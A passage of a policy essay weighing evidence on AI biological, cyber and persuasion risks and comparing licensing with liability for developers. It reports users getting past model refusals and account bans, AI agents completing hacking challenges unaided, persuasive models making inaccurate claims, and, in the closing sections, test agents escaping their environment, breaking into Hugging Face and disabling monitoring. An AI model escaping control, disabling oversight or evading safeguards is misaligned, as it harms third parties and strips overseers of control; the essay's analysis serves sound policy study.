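Conditions have also changed too quickly for the constant-rate formula. If the rate doubles every year, three years without an event limit the expected total for the period to about three, or roughly 0.4 in the first year, 0.9 in the second and 1.7 in the third. The upper limit for the fourth year is then about 3.4, whereas the formula gives one a year. Attackers also need time to prepare. Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons for several years, so someone who started with a model released in June would probably not have finished by December.

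Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. Anthropic introduced stricter protections against weapons development with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as a precaution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the model could give a malicious person capabilities they could not find elsewhere. In August, the company reduced the number of biology questions redirected to a weaker model by about 85 percent, but kept the block on virology and toxicology.

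The public has therefore never had open access to Fable 5's full abilities in biology. The lack of an attack could mean that the filters work, that nobody tried, or that the model is less useful to attackers than Anthropic thinks. Only the last two would be reasons to remove the filters, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from the lack of an attack alone.

### Near misses and failed plots

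A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because a safeguard worked or somebody was lucky. The Hugging Face break-in is one example. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so researchers can estimate how often they occur and study what prevented serious harm.

In *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) reported at least 11 terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. That is about six a year, with a 95 percent interval of about three to 11 if plots occur at random. A count of zero would give only an upper limit on the rate, but this count also gives a lower limit well above zero. The count includes only plots that researchers know about, and AI may have made little difference to some of them. Police in Montreal recently arrested a teenager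 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI, but they have released few details.

Counting failed attempts does not by itself lower the upper bound on the rate of successful attacks. Suppose that authorities learn of 40 serious attempts to carry out a biological attack in four years, all unsuccessful. The upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 percent. At ten attempts a year, the upper bound is therefore 0.75 successful attacks a year. Four years without a successful attack give the same bound, 3 ÷ 4, even if the number of attempts is unknown.

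Knowing how far each attempt got helps in estimating the risk. Suppose that 10 of the 40 groups obtained a pathogen, that two of those 10 grew a usable quantity, and that neither managed to release it. About one group every two years then reaches the final step, release. If experts estimate that one group in ten would succeed at that step, the expected rate is 0.05 attacks a year, or one every 20 years.

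An official can also recalculate when a barrier weakens. If better AI advice raised the share of groups that grow a usable quantity from 20 to 60 percent, the rate would triple to 0.15 a year. These estimates would be rough, since only two groups in the example reached that point, but the official could update them with new evidence long before anyone died. Peppin and colleagues recommended analyzing the whole chain from information to release in this way.

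The reason a plot failed also matters. If a chatbot gave bad advice, the next model may remove that obstacle, but a better model may make little difference if the plot failed because a supplier refused to sell the materials.

There is no public count of biological plots like the ICCT's, but Anthropic's September report contains the beginnings of one. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons:

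- In one case, filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya more transmissible and better at evading immunity. It came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days and later redirected blocked questions to more permissive models.
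- Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this person to Anthropic's weakest models, which mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
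- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm or see the cases as a sign of an imminent threat. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* calls them "several potential plots", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The cases are better evidence about the safeguards than about the threat. The filters worked on the subjects they covered, but determined users got around the company's other controls and could turn to competing models.

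Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Figures like this help readers judge how unusual the five cases are.

Companies are often the first to see evidence of attempted misuse, and they usually keep it private. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. The Decoder reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts of people who asked ChatGPT about such weapons but did not tell the authorities, and was not legally required to. An official who hears of no attempts therefore cannot tell whether nobody tried or a company closed an account without reporting it.

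## Why does the evidence differ between biological, cyber and persuasion risks?

The evidence on AI risks is uneven. In biology, the largest laboratory trial had 153 participants, and nobody has publicly traced an attack to a chatbot. In cybersecurity, Japanese organisations alone have reported hundreds of breaches in a month, and researchers can have an AI model attack a realistic network without human help. A single study of political persuasion can include tens of thousands of people, but nobody knows how many votes AI has changed.

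Five causes explain most of these differences: how often people attempt the harmful act, how much one observation costs, whether researchers can ethically test the act, how visible the harm is, and who holds the data.

### Five causes

Criminals try to break into computer systems every day, so a change in their methods soon affects official figures. Attempts to influence voters are also common. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, note that political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle. Serious attempts to make a biological weapon are rare, as far as anyone knows, so incident records would contain few of them even if reporting were perfect.

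When each observation costs less, a trial can include more people and give a more precise result. The Cambridge laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per participant. Hackenburg and colleagues paid members of the public £12 an hour to act as persuaders, so a 15-minute conversation cost about £3 in wages. If about half the people in a trial succeed, the difference between two groups of 76 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for two groups of 10,000. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists laboratory trials in biology with 8, 10 and 153 participants. Computer tasks like those Zhang and colleagues used avoid the expense of a laboratory but leave out the physical work.

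Ethics restricts experiments on biological risks the most. Researchers cannot ask novices to grow a dangerous virus, so they use a harmless substitute and have to argue that growing it is about as difficult. For cyber risks, they can copy a company's network onto isolated machines and have a model break into it as a criminal would, without harming anyone. Persuasion falls between the two. Researchers can test arguments for real policies on consenting adults and explain the experiment afterwards, but they cannot deceive voters to change the result of an election, because that would cause the harm they are studying.

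Some harms are also much easier to see than others. A firm knows at once when ransomware locks its files, although a spy may stay in a network unnoticed for months. The deaths from a major biological attack would be impossible to miss. Persuasion is harder to detect because voters often cannot say what changed their minds, the ballot is secret, and nobody has an obvious injury to report.

Finally, different organisations hold the data on each risk. AI companies have much of the evidence about attempts to misuse chatbots for biology, because it is in their users' chats. Evidence about cyberattacks is spread among victims, security firms, government agencies and AI companies. For persuasion, an AI company can see what a propagandist writes, a social media platform can see who reads it, and election officials know who voted. No one has all three sets of records, and the records don't show how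 anyone voted.

| Risk | Uplift trials | Incident data | Trend series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Few and costly, using harmless substitutes | Almost no attacks, and a few cases of possible misuse | Good for written tests, poor for laboratory work |
| Cyber | Several, but newer AI agents quickly overtake the results | Plentiful, but AI's role is often unclear | Good, because models can attack test systems unaided |
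| Persuasion | Many, large and cheap, but mostly about opinions | Campaigns are documented, but their effects are not | Limited, because experiments differ in method |

### Trials with human hackers

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. About half could use leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI. Participants attempted three "attack chains", each a series of steps that make up a complete attack.

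Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. AI helped most on the first questions, which suggests that it mainly helped novices get started.

The trial was probably too small to establish that novices gained more than technical participants. Suppose that half the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and that AI raised their success rate from 20 to 38 percent. The standard error of that 18-point increase would be about 10 points, so the increase would fall just short of significance in a two-sided test. The 13-point difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain, because it combines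 the chance variation in two comparisons.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. Comparing only people who finished can also understate AI's benefit. If AI enables weaker participants to finish slowly, their times raise the AI group's average.

The models often refused to help, unlike in the Cambridge trial. Half of the people with AI got a refusal, and 40 percent of those needed at least three more attempts to get past it. The trial therefore measured the help available with ordinary safeguards in place, and its results are weaker evidence of what the models could do without them.

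Hacking competitions provide larger samples. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in which 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. About 73 percent of the AI teams completed at least one, compared with 46 percent of the human teams. AI helped lower-ranked teams most, which fits the pattern in RAND's trial. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the 27-point gap is not a reliable estimate of uplift.

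*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes another live contest, with new challenges whose solutions the models could not have memorised. Some beginners used AI to learn what they didn't know and solved problems they could not have solved without it. Others went "answer shopping", repeating their prompts and hoping for a better reply. The researchers also gave the same challenges to 12 combinations of models and agent software, working without a human team.

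### When the model attacks on its own

RAND's researchers did something similar after their trial. In April 2026 they gave its challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. The researchers' prompts required no real knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in mainly to deal with stalled processes.

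The human trial came out on 28 May, after the agents had made its main finding out of date. An official who read it that day could have concluded that AI gave attackers little help, even though anyone able to install Claude Code could by then solve the same challenges.

A trial that gives people AI advice measures how much the advice improves their work. That improvement is the wrong thing to measure once the AI can do the whole job, because the person's skill then hardly matters. One person could also run many agents at once and so make more attempts. A new uplift trial could still be useful if it gave novices the agents. It would probably find a very large effect on the harder multi-step tasks, where the success rate without AI was close to zero.

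The agents' results have limits too. RAND changed both the models and the way they worked, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed to the improvement. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that an earlier model had left on the target system. More importantly, the targets had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need defenders who can detect and stop an attack.

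Cyber evidence has been cheap partly because researchers could test models on passive targets. Models now defeat these targets so easily that the results are weak evidence of how they would perform against well-defended networks. More realistic tests, with active defenders, would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. Cybersecurity may therefore come to share some of biology's problems with cost and small samples.

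### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement with a policy by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

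Instructions and extra training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. A small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a separate system, trained on persuasive conversations, picked the best of several possible replies. A legal threshold based on training computation would miss a model like this.

The most effective instruction told models to use facts and evidence, but it also made many of them less accurate. The researchers used AI to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under the instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

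False claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. Telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. In the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Accuracy is a useful measure for regulators because they can check a sample of a chatbot's claims without measuring its influence on voters.

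#### Compared with people and advertisements

A regulator also needs to know whether AI persuades better than the methods campaigns already use. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than them. Conversations with the models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. The models' advantage may come partly from holding people's attention for longer. Telling models to use information did not make all of them more persuasive, and it made GPT-4.1 less so.

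In experiments involving 6,923 people, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. This advantage seems to come from how much information AI can provide. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters.

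Persuasion effects fade over time. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 percent of the change remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

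### From opinions to votes

Even a lasting change of opinion may not change a vote. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a *Nature* experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the effect of the average political advertisement tested in 2016 and 2020. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in many of the experiments in *Nature* and *Science*.

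A 3.9-point shift measures how far voters' answers moved, not the percentage of voters who switched sides. Suppose 0 means complete support for Trump, 50 means no preference, and Trump supporters' answers are spread evenly from 0 to 50. If everyone moves up 3.9 points, only those who started above 46.1 cross the midpoint, which is about 8 percent of Trump supporters. Committed supporters tend to cluster near the end of the scale, so the true share would probably be smaller.

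People also have to encounter the chatbot and keep talking to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues stress that a voter must receive a message before accepting it, and most experiments pay participants to receive it. If a campaign in an electorate of one million got 2 percent of voters to have a long conversation, 8 percent of those changed their preference, and 40 percent of the changes lasted until polling day, it would gain 640 votes from 20,000 conversations. That could decide a very close election but would be too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

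Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They used models from 2024 and early 2025. If newer models persuade 1.5 times as many people per conversation (20.3 ÷ 13.5) and reaching voters costs the same, the range falls to about $32 to $49. However, the 2025 paper found ordinary campaigning much easier to expand, because few people may choose to discuss politics with a campaign's chatbot.

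Opinion surveys can also underestimate AI's effects. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to consider signing real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinion and on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions of the first experiment and 0.18 across eight versions of the second. With so few versions, a moderate relationship is still possible, but the results don't support using opinion as a substitute for action.

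AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore use AI to get its own supporters to vote without changing any opinions. But signing a petition is much easier than voting, and participants could sign immediately after the conversation. In a separate experiment, participants could donate from a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

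#### Tests outside surveys

Field experiments come closer to real campaigns. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes one that did not use AI. Researchers identified about 148,000 voters around Houston who were likely to distrust elections, and randomly chose about half to receive videos, text messages, television advertisements and postcards about election security. The campaign did not increase trust. The researchers could measure turnout for everyone, but trust only for the roughly 6,400 people who answered a survey. Even with an experiment this large, they could not measure whom people voted for.

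Researchers are beginning to test AI persuasion through the channels that a real campaign would use. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a social media agent that tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people, and compared its effects with those of canvassing in person. *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (University of Virginia, 2026) describes a randomised experiment planned for Brazil's October elections, in which people who distrust the electoral system talk to an AI on WhatsApp. The main outcomes in both studies are still attitudes and beliefs.

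Real campaigns may also face more suspicion than researchers do. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found no significant difference between a chatbot that said it was human and one that said it was AI. Voters may therefore care more about which side a chatbot favours than about whether they are talking to a machine.

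### The campaigns OpenAI disclosed

Covert influence campaigns leave plenty of evidence of their activity. In August, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a group of Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which is based in Israel and calls itself an "expert community".

OpenAI described further campaigns on 8 October, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials denied them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The Iranian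 operators' AI-written social media comments seemed to attract little attention.

The number of articles measures the operators' output. An official denial shows that a claim reached officials, but not how many people believed it, and the denial itself may have spread the claim further. To estimate the effect on opinion, researchers would need to know who saw the material and compare them with similar people who did not. They would also have to separate ChatGPT's contribution from the effects of the front organisation and the fake journalists, which could have operated without AI.

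OpenAI can see only part of an influence campaign. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, automate logins to social media and polish their work reports. Such records show much about how a campaign works, but not what its readers thought. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models.

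The experiments cannot fill the gap because they measured long conversations with people who had agreed to take part, while these campaigns relied mainly on articles, documents and comments. The *Science* study found that a conversation is significantly more persuasive than a single AI-written message, so applying its 9.4-point effect to everyone who saw an Iranian article would greatly exaggerate the article's influence.

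### Should every risk meet the same standard of proof?

If a government regulated a risk only after a randomised trial found a significant effect, persuasion would qualify first, because researchers can recruit enough people to detect a change of one or two points. Biological risk would not qualify on the main outcome of the trial by Hong and colleagues, but that trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably. Cyber risk would mostly not qualify either, based on a human trial whose challenges AI agents could soon solve alone.

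If the government required evidence of recorded harm instead, cyber risks would meet the standard first. Biological risks might not meet it until after a catastrophe, and persuasion risks might never meet it, because nobody can observe which votes a model changed. If the government required a test in which models complete the harmful act unaided, that would also favour rules on cyber. Requiring the same kind of evidence for all three would therefore favour rules on whichever risk it suits, even if another risk were more serious.

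There is still a good case for a common standard. If officials accept trials for one risk, incident counts for another and expert opinion for a third, people who want a rule can choose whatever evidence supports it. Developers cannot predict which evidence will count, and officials cannot easily compare risks when allocating a limited budget. A lower standard for risks that are hard to study could also favour the most frightening claims, since nobody can test them. Some risks are easy to study because the harm is common, which is a sensible reason to deal with them first.

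Shared definitions would reduce some of these differences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift study" as a main term because it does not specify the design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. Aguirre and colleagues recommend creating standard benchmarks for cyber uplift and requiring developers to report the uplift their models may provide. They also want a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity, which would combine records that different organisations now hold. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, so one body could apply the same reporting rules to several risks.

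A government could keep most of the benefits of a common standard by asking the same questions about every risk but accepting different methods of answering them. It could require an estimate of the harm with and without AI, an uncertainty range, and the results that would change the estimate. For cyber, the estimate might come from tests in which AI agents attack defended networks. For persuasion, it might combine experiments with platforms' data on who saw the material. For biology, it would have to rely more on small trials and expert judgement, so the range would be wider. If officials rejected every estimate with a wide range, they would again favour the risks that are easiest to study.

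## What evidence does licensing need, and what does liability need?

A government that wants AI developers to take more care can require them to satisfy a rule before they release a model, or make them pay if the model does harm. Economists compared licensing and liability long before anyone built a chatbot. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published the following year, named four considerations that determine which works better for a given activity:

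- whether the government or the people who create a risk know more about it;
- whether those people could pay for all the harm they might do;
- whether they might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell thought existing practice broadly made sense on these grounds. Governments mostly leave everyday accidents to the courts, and directly regulate activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. AI development has features of both.

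### The four considerations applied to AI developers

Liability works well when a company understands its own risks better than anyone else does. A company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and officials don't need to know what that is. AI developers know much more than officials about their training data, internal tests and failures. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. But intelligence agencies may know more than developers about who wants to attack, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

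A company's ability to pay matters most for the largest harms. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million a year and would cut the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. It would reduce expected damage by $1 billion a year, so it is worth taking. But if the developer could pay only $200 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution would reduce its expected payments by only $200 million a year. A company that considered only its liability payments would not take it. Shavell and other economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

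The developer may also escape a lawsuit. If claimants could trace the disaster to its model only half the time, the precaution would save the developer $100 million. Tracing is hardest when an attacker downloads a model. But AI companies have been sued over more visible harms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight cases brought by US states and five by private claimants in one week in October.

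Those eight state cases also show how courts can duplicate work. The states used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, but each state filed separately. Even so, liability costs little to administer when nothing goes wrong, whereas a licensing authority has to examine harmless models too. Few companies train the most capable models, so an authority would have few applicants. The main expense would be gathering good evidence, especially if it required laboratory trials.

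Liability therefore suits frequent, limited harms that victims can trace, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. Licensing is better suited to catastrophes, because a company could not pay for the damage. Most governments can use both, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that this is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge about the risk and companies may avoid paying for all the harm they do.

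### What each system has to prove

A licensing authority has to justify regulating a class of models before they are released, when most of them have not harmed anyone. It needs a threshold that companies can measure, and evidence that models above it are dangerous enough to justify the burden. If a company challenges the rule in the United States, a court can strike it down. To prevent that, a federal agency generally needs authority from Congress and a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence.

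A claimant in an ordinary negligence case has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that it could have foreseen this kind of harm, and that its failure caused the harm. The case concerns one event, so the relevant evidence is often a record of a few people's decisions. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentions a lawsuit in which British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. To decide a claim like that, a court needs to know what the company saw and when, and a survey of how often chatbots discuss violence would be of little help.

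US courts often decide whether a company took reasonable care using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under the formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The developer in the earlier example would be negligent, because it could have avoided $1 billion of expected damage for $500 million. Some activities, such as blasting with explosives, carry strict liability, which means that claimants have to prove that the activity caused the harm but not that the company lacked care.

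| Evidence | Use in licensing | Use in liability |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials | Estimate how much a class of models helps people, and check whether a cheaper test predicts that help | Help to show that a harm was foreseeable, and how often AI makes the difference in a group |
| Incident data | Identify common failures and the safeguards that might have stopped them | Show what a developer knew, did and caused, if the records are detailed |
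| Trend series | Help to set a threshold and decide when to revise it | Show what a developer could have expected its next model to do |

Uplift trials fit licensing better than liability because trials and licensing rules both concern groups. A court can use a trial's attributable fraction to estimate how often AI made the difference, but it still needs facts about the individual case. With incident data, detail matters more to a court than the number of records. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would be far more useful to a judge than a thousand entries from news stories, though it cannot show how common such events are. Trend series are most useful in licensing, for example in setting compute thresholds, and cannot show who caused a particular harm.

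### How a published result can make harm foreseeable

Courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable company would have known when it acted, so publication dates matter. Suppose a developer released a downloadable model in March 2026 and someone with little training later used it to make a pathogen. The developer could cite the Cambridge trial, published that February, in which novices with AI did no better than the control group at the core tasks. The claimant could reply that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling, and that Zhang and colleagues had found large gains in computer-based biology the same month.

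A developer that released the same model in December would have a weaker defence. By then Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and Rodriguez and colleagues had found that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that held back novices in Cambridge. A claimant might not need a trial of the defendant's own model. If a capability index placed that model level with one that had given people substantial help, the developer would have had reason to expect similar help from its own, although a model can match another overall and still be weaker in biology.

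The published danger also has to resemble the harm that occurred. A trial in virology would not make a break-in at a bank foreseeable.

Liability gives developers a reason not to look for danger, because a company that pays for a trial and finds uplift has created evidence against itself. Courts can also consider what a company should have known, but if nobody has tested a capability, it is hard to show what a test would have found. A licensing rule that requires every developer to run the same tests removes the advantage of not testing, and claimants can later use the results.

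### The argument for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made an influential case for regulating the most capable models before release. It gave three reasons why action after release may come too late: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and models can spread quickly through copying, theft or open release.

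One proposal would set safety standards, require companies to register and report so that officials know what they are building, and create a way to make companies comply. The standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, scrutiny by outside experts and monitoring after release. Enforcement could go as far as requiring a licence to release a model, and possibly to train one.

The Hugging Face break-in strengthens the case for acting before release, but it also shows that the timing of a licence matters. The harm occurred during a test, mostly through an unreleased model, so a licence required for release would not yet have applied. To prevent such harm, a rule would have to cover training and internal testing, when much less evidence about the model exists.

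The main objection follows from Shavell's point about knowledge. Regulators would depend on the largest developers for much of their information, and those companies could influence the standards in ways that keep out smaller competitors. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this danger. The objection is strong against letting regulators block models based on uncertain tests, but much weaker against requiring developers to test and report, because that gives officials some of the knowledge they lack.

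### The argument for liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that no company or insurer could pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes charging developers for that risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation. If a model caused a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, its developer would pay for the uninsurable risk it took as well as for the actual harm. Weil also favours strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance.

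Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion. The same weakness has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. Punitive damages after the smaller accident would then need to be:

$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion

Before release, the developer would face a 10 percent chance of paying $10 billion, so its expected payment would equal the expected loss from the catastrophe. It would have a financial reason to prevent a disaster that might bankrupt it before it could pay. Officials would not have to decide in advance which safeguards the developer should use.

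The main objection is that a court would have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, for which evidence is weakest. Parry and colleagues' panel gave estimates for a major human-caused outbreak that spanned a 200-fold range even within the middle half. If experts disagreed that much about a model's risk, the damages they supported would differ as much. A near miss would help the court by showing how far events went, but it would not show how often similar events would end in catastrophe.

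US law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and in 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, a punitive award of nine times that would be $450 million, less than 5 percent of the amount in the example. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limits.

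### Federal restrictions since June 2026

The US government has restricted the release of leading models without passing a licensing law. On 2 June the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, then design a voluntary process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

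Ten days later, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, as Lee (2026) describes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI had confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

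The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That fits what happened to both companies, since each needed the government's agreement to sell its best model freely. The system lacks the published criteria a licence would normally have. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a series of interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules.

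The evidence behind the June restriction is unclear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the restriction to security fears. If officials feared that attackers could get around the model's filters, they needed to know how many people could do so, which questions the model would then answer and how much the answers would help. An uplift trial without the filters could have measured that help, though not within days.

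The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic for almost a year over military uses of Claude. Commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the dispute mattered more than security, and calls the resulting system "arbitrary". Published evidence would have made that suggestion easier to judge. The government does not appear to have published any test results that explain the limited release of GPT-5.6.

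The legal basis was also uncertain. An article in Just Security argues that mandatory licensing would need authority from Congress that the order does not invoke. The government used export controls for the restriction on Anthropic. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that these controls are a poor fit, partly because in May 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled goods. But as long as companies comply without going to court, no judge examines the government's authority or its evidence.

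The classified benchmark could help because it would apply the same test to every model. According to another article in Just Security, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting AI models "just like an FDA drug". Drug makers usually have to show in controlled trials what a medicine does to patients, whereas the benchmark would measure only what a model can do, and would cover hacking but not biology. Keeping the benchmark secret may stop developers from training models to pass it, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold corresponds to real danger. The administration reportedly finished the wider framework in early August and decided not to publish it.

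### California's suit against OpenAI

California took the other route on 16 November, when it sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models, without the safeguards on its public products, in an environment that agents could escape. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out and were misusing other organisations' resources.

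The suit depends on records of what OpenAI knew before the agents reached Hugging Face. It does not depend on an uplift trial, because no human attacker needed help. The state's most useful public evidence is probably the decision to let the test continue after the warning of 27 June. The count of more than 80 incidents is less useful until the court knows how many occurred before the attack and how closely they resembled it.

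Some of the other evidence is too recent to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack in July. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring, and a research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This evidence is relevant to whether the danger continues, which matters because the state wants a court order to change the company's practices.

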